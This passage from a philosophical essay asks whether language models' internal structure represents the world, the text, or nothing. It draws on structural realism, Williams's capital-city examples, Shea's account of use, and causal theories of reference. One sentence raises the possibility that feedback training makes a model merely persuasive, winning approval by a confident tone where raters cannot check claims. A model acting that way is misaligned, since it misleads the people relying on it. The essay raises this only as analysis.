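A more direct argument that text can convey only structure starts from Henri Poincaré's claim that people cannot communicate their sensations, only the relations between them. I cannot put the look of a shade of green into words, but I can tell you that it is darker than another. W. V. Quine imagined a man entering a room that nobody else has seen and reporting what is there. Quine thought the listeners would learn only the structure of the room's contents. If they had been in the room too, they could have connected his report with their own perceptions.

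If this view is right, a text-trained model is like someone who hears a room described but has never been in one. Human listeners have usually seen other rooms, so they can guess what the chairs look like. People blind from birth who learn about colours from conversation are perhaps closer to the model, but they have other senses to draw on.

The modest position about models is that they know how things are related without knowing what the things are. This attributes more knowledge to them than Russell's view would. Frigg and Votsis warn that an epistemic structural realist does not claim to know unobserved relations in full either. A full-blown realist thinks we know what "denser than" is, while an epistemic structural realist thinks we know only its formal properties, such as transitivity.

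The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three versions of the view, which can be adapted to models as follows:

| What people cannot know | What they can know | The same claim about a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The individual things | Their properties and relations | It knows that mercury is a liquid and denser than iron |
| The things and their intrinsic properties | Their relations to other things | It knows that mercury is denser than iron |
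| The things, their properties and their relations | The structure of those relations | It knows that mercury bears some transitive, asymmetric relation to iron |

The first two versions fit the slogan and the way people usually talk about what models know. Russell held the third, which is also the one the argument from transmission supports, since a model learns the word "denser" from text the same way it learns "mercury".

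The structure in a model may come from the world or from the model's design. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, applied structuralist categories to five machine learning papers to see what their authors assumed. Three papers treated structures as human constructions imposed for practical purposes, which Culcu calls structural idealism. None fit structural realism, which Culcu defines as the view that structures exist in nature and science discovers them. Because one person classified only five papers, the counts are weak evidence about the field, and they don't show what models know.

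Culcu suggests a useful test. If networks are discovering real patterns, then networks of different designs should converge. Jha and colleagues translated between embedding models, which is some evidence of convergence and counts against the idea that each model's design simply imposes its own structure. But all those models learned from human writing, so they may have converged on patterns in the writing.

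### Meaning without reference

The modest position is closest to a theory of meaning that Piantadosi and Hill defend. They argue that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, the way it relates to other concepts in a person's thinking. A postage stamp, in their example, could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or consist of a pheromone that intelligent ants put on their letters. Nobody who understands the word has considered all these cases, so the set of things it refers to cannot fix the concept. In every case, someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Similarly, the equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them, and people can use it without being able to say what force ultimately is.

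On this account, what matters is how a model's internal states relate to each other. Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach a model many of the right relations, because people's concepts produced the text. They compare this to how physicists can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a multidimensional system from a one-dimensional record of its behaviour. The comparison shows that a limited record can contain more information than one would expect, but not that text is such a record. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that some properties of the real meaning could plausibly be inferred from text.

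Both positions accept that a model has the structure, but they disagree about what it lacks. For an epistemic structural realist, things have natures, and a model that has only the structure lacks knowledge of them. Piantadosi and Hill see reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role, important for some concepts and irrelevant for others, such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine". On their view, a model that has never encountered water is missing part of the role of "water", much as people were before they discovered its chemical composition, but it still has some of the word's meaning.

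They also claim that the right relations let you determine what a word refers to. An epistemic structural realist who accepts Newman's objection would deny that structure alone can do this. The postage stamp is not a convincing counterexample, because someone who works out that an ant's pheromone is a stamp must already be able to recognise letters and deliveries. They can identify the stamp by its conceptual role only because they can already connect some of the other concepts with things.

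Arai and Tsugawa (2024) move further from reference in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*. They apply Robert Brandom's theory that meaning lies in the inferences people draw and the norms that govern them, and they reject the idea that language works by mirroring the world. They therefore don't have to explain how a model's words connect with things, but they also give up the claim that the structure we know belongs to the world, which is what makes structural realism a form of realism.

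### What a model observes

The comparison between a model and a scientist breaks down at the observation words. This follows from how a Ramsey sentence is built. In the theory about radium, only R becomes a variable. F and C keep their ordinary meanings, and they tie the sentence to fogged plates and clicking counters. A text-trained model has never observed a rock, a plate or a click. If a variable must replace every predicate for something the model has not observed, then F and C have to go too:

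∃X∃Y∃Z[∀x(Yx → Xx) ∧ ∀x(Xx → Zx)]

In words, there are three properties such that whatever has the first has the second, and whatever has the second has the third. The sentence is no longer restricted to rocks, and it is not about radium or anything else in particular. Being a dog, being a mammal and being an animal satisfy it, and so does any single property used three times. A sentence built from everything a model has read would be much harder to satisfy, but a longer list of relations among unidentified things would still not identify them.

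Structural realists have faced a similar problem. Psillos objected that uninterpreted equations yield no predictions. The reply, as Frigg and Votsis explain it, is that a structural realist gives up full knowledge only of the unobservable part of a theory and keeps the observable part unchanged. This reply works for Worrall's position because scientists can see and hear the results of their experiments. It does not help a model that has observed neither radium nor the photographic plates it fogs. A person who has only read about radium differs from the model in the same way, because that person has usually heard clicking sounds.

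A defender of the modest position could answer that the model does observe strings of text. It can tell "radium" from "rhubarb" and detect the order in which strings appear. Its observation words would then be expressions like "comes just before", applied to strings, and its Ramsey sentence would assert that something unobserved produces text with these patterns. This is much closer to Russell's version than to Worrall's, because Russell also treated tables and rabbits as unobserved and started from something more directly observed.

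I think this is the best form of the position, but it changes what the model could know about. The predictions that can be checked against its training data are about text, just as the scientist's are about plates and counters. The immediate cause of text is people writing, so Russell's inference from effects to the structure of their causes would lead first to what those people believed and chose to write down, and only through them to rocks and rabbits.

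## The view that models represent human descriptions and not the world

If text is evidence first of people and what they wrote, a model trained on it may represent only that. On this view, the model's structure is about the describers' writing, or the language or practice behind it, and the model has no distal content, meaning it doesn't represent the things described. Its vectors may still match the world, but only as a by-product.

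### A match as a side effect

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, says that anyone who finds a match between the structure of a model and the structure of the world has to rule out the possibility that the model represents only human descriptions. His example is colour. Several language models give similar vectors to words for similar colours, so the arrangement of the vectors partly matches the arrangement of the colours. But writers use words like "turquoise" and "navy" in characteristic contexts, and these patterns of use may match the arrangement of the colours too. If so, a model that had captured only the patterns of use would still match the colours.

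The nearer match seems to explain the model's behaviour better, partly because the colours can affect pretraining only through the text. If W is the state of the world, T the training text and M the resulting model, then P(M | T, W) = P(M | T). Once the text is known, further facts about the world don't help predict how the model will turn out.

The view that models represent human descriptions also seems to do better where those descriptions disagree with the world. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most still write "Warsaw". A model trained before the move also answers "Warsaw", which is now wrong but predicts what people write as well as it did before. He thinks there are probably many real cases where the most common pairing is not the correct one, such as "Australia" with "Sydney" and "Nigeria" with "Lagos". Training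 that rewards only likely continuations would not correct a mistake that most writers make.

These are good reasons for caution, but they don't settle the question, because the same reasoning would apply to human perception. Once we know the image on a person's retina, further facts about the tomato in front of them don't help us predict their brain's immediate response, yet few people conclude that we see only our retinas. The Warsaw case has a similar weakness. Someone who missed the news would also answer "Warsaw", and we would say that they had a false belief about Poland rather than a true one about word frequencies.

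A better reason to treat the two cases differently is that a person who misjudges where a tomato is will fail to pick it up, whereas pretraining measures only errors in predicting text. But a system trained only to predict text might still keep track of the world to do so. Williams points out that if the text so far suggests a writer who is bad at geography, a model could start from the actual capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. This could be efficient if thousands of writers describe the same countries with different mistakes, because the model could use one set of facts for all of them.

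Training on human ratings complicates the argument further, because raters can mark an answer down for being false. The truth therefore has some influence on the model apart from how often people write it. Williams leaves the question open for this reason and proposes an experiment that would vary the two matches separately. His argument shows that a match with the world is not enough to establish distal content, but not that the model represents patterns of word use instead.

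### The geography of Middle-earth

Fiction looks like a cleaner test, because there is no real place for the model to represent. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, tried to recover the geography of J. R. R. Tolkien's invented Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit*. They used much the same technique that Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language encodes geographical information*, had applied to American cities in newspaper text.

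The technique is much simpler than a language model. A program counts how often each pair of city names occurs together in the text, which gives 45 counts for ten cities. Multidimensional scaling, which Shepard and Chipman used for the American states, then treats the counts as similarities and turns them into a map. The last step is to compare each city's position on the map with its true longitude and latitude. For Middle-earth, the counts predicted the cities' longitude and latitude in Tolkien's world.

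Louwerse and Benesh also asked people to draw the cities' locations. Some had read the books, and others had memorised a map without reading them. The two groups' estimates were very similar, but according to *Geographical Estimates are Explained by Perceptual Simulation and Language Statistics* (Tillman, Hutchinson and Louwerse, 2013), the map group's were closer to the true layout and the readers' were closer to the layout computed from the text.

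According to the argument from fiction, a language model learns the same kind of structure from Tolkien as from newspapers, and by the same process. The structure learned from Tolkien doesn't represent places in the world, because the places he describes don't exist. On this argument, the structure learned from newspapers therefore doesn't represent places either, and both structures represent something about the texts.

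*Reconstructing Maps from Text* (Avery, Goldstone and Jones, 2020) gives this view some support. The researchers controlled which words occurred together in the text. They found that traditional models of word meaning, which are based on the contexts in which words occur, could reproduce maps only if the city names occurred together directly. These models therefore depend on which names writers mention together. But the researchers also built a model that works from stored instances, and it could reconstruct maps regardless of how often the names occurred together. So some methods of learning from text depend on direct co-occurrence, but not all do.

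One reply is that Tolkien borrowed from real geography, so his text does carry information about a real place. Dummies' *Exploring the Diverse Lands of Middle-earth* cites a letter in which he put Hobbiton and Rivendell at about the latitude of Oxford, and Minas Tirith, some 600 miles further south, at about that of Florence. But a few latitudes do not determine a layout, and the study compared its results with Middle-earth, not with Europe. Tolkien also borrowed the general way distance works, since his travellers take longer to reach distant places and pass through the places in between, as real travellers do. A model could learn this from the novels, and it would be true of real space, but the name "Rivendell" would still not refer to anything.

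Another reply is that failed representation is still representation. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* discusses a similar point about maps. An inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon, and someone who uses it to navigate Brussels is misusing it. So it is reasonable to say that a structure can represent a place badly, or even represent a place that does not exist. But then something other than the match between map and place determines what the map represents. Anyone who uses this reply must therefore give up the belief that shared structure is enough for reference.

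The weakest step in the argument from fiction is the assumption that the same process produces the same kind of content. A court artist and a cartoonist may draw faces in the same way, but only the court artist's drawing is of a particular person, because that person was sitting in the courtroom. Similarly, reporters have been to Seattle, but nobody has been to Rivendell. The texts about the two places therefore came about differently, though the resulting layouts need not show this.

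Another reason to doubt this view is that people use word patterns too. Tillman and colleagues asked 93 students whether pairs of American cities were close together. When the screen showed a pair in the wrong order, for example with the southern city above the northern one, how often the names appeared in that order in a very large collection of text helped predict how quickly students answered. The actual distance between the cities also helped predict this. The students seem to have relied partly on patterns in language, but their answers were still about cities. A model could likewise use word patterns without representing only words.

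### Three accounts of what is represented instead

If the content does stop at language, the next question is what in language the model represents. Ruyant draws on the philosophy of scientific models and treats a language model as something people use to draw inferences about something else, as they use a map to draw inferences about a city. When a model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", the output could represent a type of astronomical object, or it could represent an English word that people can then use to talk about such objects. Ruyant thinks it represents the word.

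He gives three reasons. First, some tokens are only fragments of words. One model splits "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", which do not stand for parts of anything in the world. Second, language models learn from text, whereas a model of molecules learns from data about molecules. Third, their makers call them models of language.

None of these arguments is strong, and Ruyant himself grants that they are debatable. The word "dog" refers to dogs even though the letter "d" does not stand for part of a dog. People also produce data about molecules, using instruments and conventions, so the contrast with text is partly a matter of degree. A name shows at most what the makers had in mind.

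In his positive account, he argues that norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents, and that the makers largely set these norms. They filter the training text to leave out insults and favor writing that resembles trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Later they train the model to behave as a helpful assistant. The resulting model represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions that the makers have constructed and that is not a natural part of English. Its outputs are usually imaginary members of this class. Talking to a chatbot is therefore like a game of make-believe about how a conversation would go, although an imaginary email becomes a real one when somebody sends it.

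Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, thinks the target is a real language. He relies on Noam Chomsky's distinction between an I-language, the system in a speaker's head, and an E-language, which is external to any one speaker. Grindrod takes the E-language to be public and social, belonging to a community, and he argues that language models can serve as scientific models of it. Linguists could study the model in place of the language, but they would still have to build a theory of the language themselves.

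He doesn't think the models are good guides to the system in the head. GPT-3 learned from about 500 billion tokens, far more than any child hears, and a network could probably learn languages that no child could. These differences matter less if the aim is to study the public language. To support that use of the models, he cites evidence that grammatical relations can be extracted from their vectors, and that distances between vectors predict people's judgments of how closely a word's senses are related.

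A language model that assigns sensible probabilities to sentences nobody has written before must have captured something that extends beyond its training data. This counts against the objection that it is a model only of those data, a conclusion the side-effect argument would also naturally suggest. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt argue that models can capture the modal structure of natural language, which could be what extends beyond the data. Modal structure concerns what could or would happen as well as what does happen, and includes causes, laws and probabilities.

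Ladyman and Nefdt compare language models to Kepler's model of the solar system. Kepler's model implies that Venus, as seen from Earth, must have a full set of phases like the Moon's, because its orbit lies inside the Earth's. But the model includes no forces, so it does not explain why the planets move as they do. It captures some of what has to happen without capturing all the causes. Similarly, a language model may predict that English speakers will say "the old dog barked" and not "dog the old barked" without using the mechanism in speakers' heads. Ladyman and Nefdt require persistent predictive success as a sign that a model has captured such structure, but they do not require an isomorphism.

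The three accounts disagree about a model whose makers have removed a common insult from its training text. For Ruyant, the model has no defect, because the insult is not in the class that the makers want it to represent. For Grindrod, the model is incomplete as a model of English, but he sets such commercial choices aside and considers what a model without them could contribute. For Ladyman and Nefdt, the model is incomplete in one respect, as scientific models generally are.

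Factual knowledge is a harder case, particularly for those who think the target is a natural language. Ruyant points out that models can report that the International Astronomical Union stopped classifying Pluto as a planet in 2006. This is not a rule of English, and someone can speak perfect English without knowing it. Ladyman and Nefdt accept that scientific models can have surplus structure that represents nothing in the target, but if the target is a natural language, the surplus would include much of what people consult language models for.

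Ruyant can include the fact about Pluto, because an appropriate answer has to meet the makers' factual standards. But then which answers are appropriate depends partly on the solar system, and a model that matches the class of appropriate answers must to that extent match the solar system too. Ruyant also regards asking chatbots factual questions as a misuse that vendors encourage, but if the norms changed and this use became accepted, his own theory would seem to allow chatbots' outputs to represent the world.

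All three accounts also concern what a model represents for the people who study or use it. A paper map represents Lisbon for its readers, although nothing in the paper processes information about Lisbon. It is a separate question whether a model's internal states have content that explains the model's processing. Someone could accept Grindrod's account and still think some of those states are about dogs.

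### Whether language describes anything

In *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026), the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz draws the more radical conclusion that language has always been able to generate its own continuations without any grounding in the world. He imagines archaeologists finding tablets in an unknown script and someone discovering an algorithm that predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. We would still want to know what the symbols meant. Barenholtz thinks language models put us in the same position with our own writing. The models represent each word only by its relations to other words and have no contact with anything red or far away, yet they learn to talk. On his account, meaning lies in how language produces more language, imagery and eventually coordinated action.

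In a response published below the essay, John Bishop compares this with the work of the Oxford linguist Roy Harris. Harris also rejected the idea that words are fixed labels for an independent world and thought of language as something people do. But for Harris, language exists in particular acts by people with bodies and histories, who make meaning afresh each time. Bishop argues that, from this perspective, Barenholtz has found the structure of an archive, not of language. Another commenter, Phillip Hart, objects that the structure needs an explanation. People created it, and they learn language partly by hearing others use words for things around them.

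Hart's objection seems more damaging because it does not depend on accepting Harris's theory. A program could also continue a harbour master's record of the tides well from its earlier entries, without any contact with the sea. Yet each entry still describes the height of the water, and the record is predictable because the tides are. The fact that text can be continued from earlier text therefore does not show that it describes nothing. Barenholtz's conclusion would also be awkward for anyone who thinks that models represent human descriptions, since it would leave no descriptions of the world for them to represent.

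## The view that structure counts only when it is used

Most philosophers who defend structural representation hold that a structural correspondence gives a system's internal states content only if the system's own processing uses it and succeeds at some task because of it. A correspondence used in this way is called an exploited correspondence. Similarly, a harbour master's record matches the tides even if nobody reads it, but it helps only the sailors who do. On this view, a text-trained model could represent the world, but measuring how well its vectors match the world is not enough to show that it does. One also has to know what the model's processing responds to and what counts as success for it.

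### What use adds to resemblance

Resemblance is too common to explain representation by itself. Williams warns that a theory based on it alone would count any structure as a representation and leave its content radically indeterminate. Newman's objection is a precise version of this problem. Resemblance is also symmetric. The four towns on the road from Arden to Dorn match the four piano notes as well as the notes match the towns, but nobody thinks that Arden represents C. Resemblance alone also cannot explain why an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon.

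Philosophers have suggested various additions, for example that the system must interpret the structure or let it guide action. Williams relies mainly on the version in Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Suppose that a relation V among a system's internal states corresponds to a relation H among things outside it. For Shea, the correspondence gives the states content if it meets three conditions:

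1. The system's processing is sensitive to V.
2. H, and the things it relates, matter to the system.
3. The correspondence explains the system's success at its tasks directly, and not by way of some other correspondence.

The standard example is the place cells of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each cell is most active when the animal is in a particular place. Cells for adjacent places have strong excitatory connections, so they tend to be active together. According to several models of route planning, a rat can also run this network without moving and use the connections to find the shortest route to a goal.

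If those models are right, place cells meet all three conditions. The planning depends on the connections between cells, the rat needs to get to real places, and it gets there quickly because strongly connected cells correspond to adjacent places. If two cells were strongly connected but their places were on opposite sides of a wall, the rat would plan a route through the wall.

Shea's example of a correspondence that fails is neuron colour. Suppose the neurons in a person's brain differ slightly in hue, and someone pairs them with nearby trees so that darker neurons go with taller trees. The match could be perfect, but no process in the brain uses differences in hue as input. Williams adds the case of a frog whose patterns of neural activity happen to match the layout of asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog's brain may well be sensitive to the relations among those patterns, but the asteroids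 have nothing to do with the frog's success. The condition about other correspondences deals with side effects, such as when a model matches the colours only because it matches the use of colour words.

On this view, the model's success has to depend on how well its distances match those on the road. Suppose the imagined model answers questions about the four towns, such as "Which is closer to Dorn, Arden or Bray?", by comparing the distances between its vectors. It gets ten of the 12 possible questions right. It gets the other two wrong because its vectors put Arden closer than Bray to both Colne and Dorn, whereas Bray is closer to both on the road. Correcting the distances would raise the score to 12, and scrambling them would probably lower it. If the model answered from memorised sentences instead, its distances could match the road perfectly without affecting its answers.

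### Whether processing responds to the relations

Williams divides the problem for text-trained models into two questions. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether the model's processing responds to the relations inside the model. The second, success relevance, is whether the match between those relations and something outside the model explains how well the model performs.

His main evidence on causal sensitivity comes from a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They gave language models a prompt with France's capital as an example and asked for Poland's. In certain layers, the network added a vector to its current state that changed the answer it would have given from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, and it changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu".

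The model therefore seems to use the step from a country to its capital, not just to have vectors from which researchers can calculate it. But the evidence is incomplete. The added vector often moved the right city up the ranking of possible next tokens without making it the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. Williams also goes beyond the study when he speculates that the model works out the step from "France" to "Paris" and then takes the same step from "Poland". He leaves the question of whether and how a network does this to future research.

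Even a complete account of this mechanism would cover only one relation. Much of the evidence that models match the world comes from representational similarity analysis, which compares distances between vectors. A model could use the step from country to capital and ignore the distance between two countries. Williams therefore thinks that researchers must test each relation separately. Showing that a change to a single internal state changes the answer is also not enough, because the state might have that effect regardless of how it relates to other states. Søgaard is right that a model's own processing uses its structure, but that processing may not use the parts that match the world.

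### What counts as success

Success relevance is harder to establish because it depends on what the model's task is. We can describe a model as answering questions about capitals or as predicting the next token, and a model that succeeds under one description usually succeeds under the other. Williams gives an exception in which Poland's capital has moved from Warsaw to Kraków but most writers have not heard about it. A model that still gives "Warsaw" as the capital would usually predict the next token correctly but answer the question wrongly.

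| Answer | If the task is to name the capital | If the task is to predict what people write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Warsaw", before the move | Success | Success |
| "Warsaw", after the move | Failure | Success |
| "Kraków", after the move | Success | Failure |

When the government moves to a new capital, nothing inside the model changes, but its structure matches the world less well. If the model's task is to name capitals, its answer is now wrong, so the match with the world seems to matter to its success. If its task is to predict text, it does as well as before despite the worse match. Without a principled way to choose between these descriptions of the task, what the model represents would depend on which one an observer prefers.

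Williams takes the principle from Shea, who looks at what made a system's behaviour persist. Behaviour can persist because of natural selection, learning from feedback, or its contribution to the system's own survival. Frogs, for instance, have kept snapping at little black flying things because such things have usually been nutritious, not because they were little and black. A frog's task is therefore to catch food, and it fails when it catches something that only looks like a fly.

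Pretraining rewards probable continuations whether they are true or false. True sentences may be more common in a good collection of text, but on Williams's account their probability, rather than their truth, shapes the model. A purely pretrained model's task is therefore to predict text.

Training on human feedback works differently, because raters can reject an answer for being false. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers raters prefer, and its scores guide further training of the language model. Williams concludes that this training can give a model the task of answering truthfully.

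The conclusion may be too quick, because raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Raters who had missed the news from Poland would still prefer "Warsaw", so perhaps the model's task is only to please them. But the frog's habit persists because what it catches is usually food, even though the frog is sometimes wrong. Similarly, if raters usually approve of true answers because they are true, then truth helps explain why the model gives them. This is plausible for capitals, which a rater can look up, but much less so for claims that raters cannot check, where a confident tone alone may win approval. The same model could then have the task of being truthful on some subjects and merely persuasive on others.

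### Feedback and function

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They accept that a mapping between vectors and the world can contribute to reference, but they give the main role to information and history. In the published version (2026), they require that a system's internal states stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world, and that a history of selection has given those states the function of carrying this information.

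A model's states can carry information about dogs because people who have dealt with dogs wrote the text it was trained on. But smoke also carries information about fire without representing it, and smoke by itself can't be mistaken. Having a function makes error possible. Some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, because evolution selected them for it. When an optical illusion makes them respond where there is no edge, they misrepresent what is there.

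In the 2023 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguished a model's proximate function from its ultimate function. Its proximate function is to predict the next token, and success at this depends only on language. Human feedback can add the ultimate function of producing true statements, and success at that depends on what the world is like. A model can have this function even if it often fails to perform it. Similarly, prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator, but their states still represent predators.

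The later version gives pretraining a larger role. In the 2023 version, a model without feedback training could get a standard of truth from its prompt. A user might list some colour words with their numerical codes and ask for the code of another colour, which sets a standard of correctness for that exchange only. In a blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that training on text prediction may sometimes be enough. A model trained to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board, because doing so helps it predict the next move. Training would then have selected those states for the information they carry.

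This is compatible with Williams's view that a pretrained model's task is to predict text. A system's purpose can differ from the function of one of its parts, as a clock is for showing the time although its spring stores energy. But the argument applies less clearly to capital cities. The rules of a game determine which moves are legal in a given position, so a model that loses track of the board will soon make mistakes. What people write about Australia depends much more loosely on the facts, and a model may be able to predict much of it without them.

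On this account, adding a camera or a body to a model may do nothing for reference, because what matters is whether the body's successes and failures shape the model. In SayCan, a robotic system from 2022, a language model breaks a request such as cleaning up a spilled drink into steps that the robot can carry out. If the robot fails to find a sponge, the failure does not change the language model, so the robot's movements give the model's states no new function. More recent systems, such as RT-2, continue training the network on data from robots, and this training can select internal states for their contribution to successful movement.

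Wolfgang Stegemann objects, in a comment below the blog post, that meaning still comes from outside the model, from the people who write the text, set the training targets and interpret the results. People do set the standard, but they also bred and trained the sheepdog, and the dog still responds to sheep. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, points out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they work well, and asks what the difference is. Coelho Mollo and Millière could perhaps accept that some controllers represent something, since they do not claim that a system with content understands anything or has a mind.

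A more serious limitation is that feedback can cover only some of what a model has learned. Suppose no rated answer depended on the model's vector for "lemur". The vector would have survived feedback training because nothing changed it, not because it helped the model give true answers. A defender could reply that feedback selects general mechanisms rather than individual vectors. The study of capitals offers some support for this, since the same added vector worked for many countries. If ratings of answers about France reinforced such a mechanism, it would have the same function for questions about Somalia.

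### Identical models with different histories

Søgaard objects that if content depends on history, two identical models could have different contents. Suppose one model got its weights from pretraining followed by human feedback, and another reached exactly the same weights by coincidence through pretraining alone. The two would respond to every prompt in the same way. Yet on this view, if Poland then moved its capital, the answer "Warsaw" would be a mistake from the first model but not from the second.

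A historical theorist can reply that many ordinary properties depend on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote has the same paper and ink as a real one, and buys as much until somebody traces it, but it is still a forgery. The theorist can also say that the weights already explain each answer, and that content is not supposed to. The history explains why the first model has weights that produce true answers, and provides a standard by which an answer can be wrong.

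This reply is consistent, but it makes content less useful to people who study models. They usually look for representations to predict what a model will do. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves hold that a good theory of content should help predict what happens when someone intervenes on a model's states. Two identical models would react identically to any intervention, so the difference in content between them could not help predict the result.

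The difference might not last long, though. On Shea's account, what helps a system persist also helps determine its task. If a company keeps the second model in service because its answers are true, that model starts to acquire the same task as the first. By the same reasoning, a model with no feedback training might acquire the task of being truthful if its developers chose it over other models for its accuracy. The contrast between pretraining and feedback would then be less sharp than Williams suggests.

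### Separating the world from the words

A model's task alone does not show which structure the model uses to perform it. A pretrained model might predict text using the actual relations between countries and capitals, or only patterns in how people use the names. Williams proposes an experiment to find out. It requires cases where the patterns of use differ from the actual relations, such as Australia, which writers probably mention more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra.

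The experimenter would choose a layer of the network and adjust its geometry in two ways, once to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely and once to match the pattern of word use more closely, then compare how much each adjustment improved the model's performance. For a purely pretrained model, performance means giving a higher probability to what people actually write, and for a model trained on feedback it means giving more true answers. If the model relies on the facts, then at some layer improving the match with the world should help more than improving the match with word use, and weakening the match with the world should do more harm than weakening the match with word use.

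If a model starts from the facts and then adjusts to each writer, moving it towards Canberra could help it predict even text full of references to Sydney. Researchers have altered models' spatial features and changed how well the models answer geographical questions, but Williams points out that the researchers tested only the match with the world, not the rival match.

The rival structure is also hard to define. A simple count of how often two names occur together may link Australia more strongly with Sydney than with Canberra, but a model learns much more than such counts, probably including the fact that "Canberra" is the usual word after "the capital of Australia is". If the rival structure included everything about what people write in every context, the world could not match the model better, because success for a pretrained model means matching those patterns. The experiment can therefore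 compare the world only with a limited set of patterns. Even if the world matched better, a defender of the rival explanation could still suggest a richer set.

Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, has a more general worry about Shea's requirement that the correspondence explain success without mediation by another correspondence. She thinks "unmediated" is a pragmatic notion, so what counts as a direct explanation depends partly on the interests of the person asking. A rat, for example, finds its way by sights and smells. A biologist who studies foraging may explain the rat's success by the match between its place cells and the places themselves, while one who studies the senses may say that the cells match patterns of sights and smells, which in turn match the places. Neither seems mistaken. Similarly, someone who wants to know why a language model predicts text so well may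 stop at patterns of word use, but someone who wants to know why its directions get travellers to the right city has to mention the city.

Williams's experiment partly answers Egan. Once the measure of success is settled, the experimenter does not choose which adjustment improves performance more. But the experiment works only where descriptions differ from the world. When writers describe something accurately and in detail, any change that brings a model closer to their descriptions also brings it closer to the thing described. The experiment may therefore not show, on the subjects that text covers best, whether the model is using its match with the world or its match with the descriptions.

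## The view that reference is inherited through chains of human writers

Some philosophers think it matters little whether a model relies on its match with the world or with the descriptions, because the words in the descriptions already refer to the world. When a reporter writes "Warsaw", the word refers to a city. A model that learns the word from such reports can use it for the same city, much as a schoolchild who has never been to Poland can. Philosophers call the series of uses leading back from the model's word to the city a causal-historical chain. The model does not need information about the chain itself. The dispute is mostly about what a receiver of the word has to do to join the chain.

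### Names, trees and an island

The theory was originally about people. Many philosophers once thought that a name refers to whoever fits the information a speaker associates with it. Saul Kripke attacked this view in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) illustrate his point in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* with Luke, a student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke texts a friend that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If Luke's information determined the reference, his "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his text would be true. But it is false, so it must be about Peano.

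A defender of the older theory might answer that Luke also believes Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano". But that belief could be false too. If they had called both mathematicians "Georg Kreisel", and historians had introduced the present names later, Luke would still refer to Peano.

In Kripke's alternative, someone first names a thing, in an event he calls a baptism, and other people then learn the name from each other. He adds that each learner must intend to use the name "with the same reference as the man from whom he heard it". Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, so their "Napoleon" refers to the aardvark.

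Hilary Putnam extended the idea to words for kinds of things in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Most English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech. But if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they are wrong, so their word "beech" must already refer to beeches. Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour. A few experts can recognise beeches, and everyone else defers to them, using the word for whatever the experts use it for.

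Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has the chemical composition XYZ instead of H2O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but each population's word referred to its own liquid. Suppose that the writings of the two planets from that time match letter for letter. Two models trained on them in the same way would have the same embedding space. If the models' words refer at all, and if Putnam is right, "water" would refer to H2O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's, a difference that the structure of the embedding space could not explain.

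Gareth Evans showed in *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973) that a name's reference can change even when the chain is intact. "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard from sailors and applied it to the island. He presumably intended to use the name as they did, so he met Kripke's condition, and today's uses go back through him to theirs. But the name now refers to the island. Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information its users associate with it. After centuries of maps and voyages, nearly all of that information comes from the island.

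The name "Madagascar" is no problem for a language model, since almost every text it learns from uses it for the island. But a model could make a mistake like Marco Polo's. Suppose it merges reports about two chemists called Anna Weber and writes about them as one person. An intact chain connected every use it learned from to one of the chemists, but it is not clear which of them the model's own "Anna Weber" refers to. On Evans's proposal, the name would refer to whichever chemist was the source of most of the information. If neither was, perhaps it would refer to nobody.

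### Extending the chain to a model

Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke with ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell the same sentence about Peano. The trail has no connection to Peano, so it isn't about him. A language model might train on the sentence Luke read and produce a similar one. Sceptics object that the model has access only to the forms of words. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these forms have histories of use, and that a word's history can determine what it refers to even if the user doesn't know that history.

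They do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. They argue that this depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community in the right way, and that models' apparently ordinary conversation is some evidence that they do. They end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who is even more isolated than Lyre's Papageno. He has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He becomes a competent user, and when he writes about Peano, he seems to refer to Peano. The example is persuasive evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. But Izzy, like Papageno, differs from a model because he has a human mind and can presumably intend to use names as others do.

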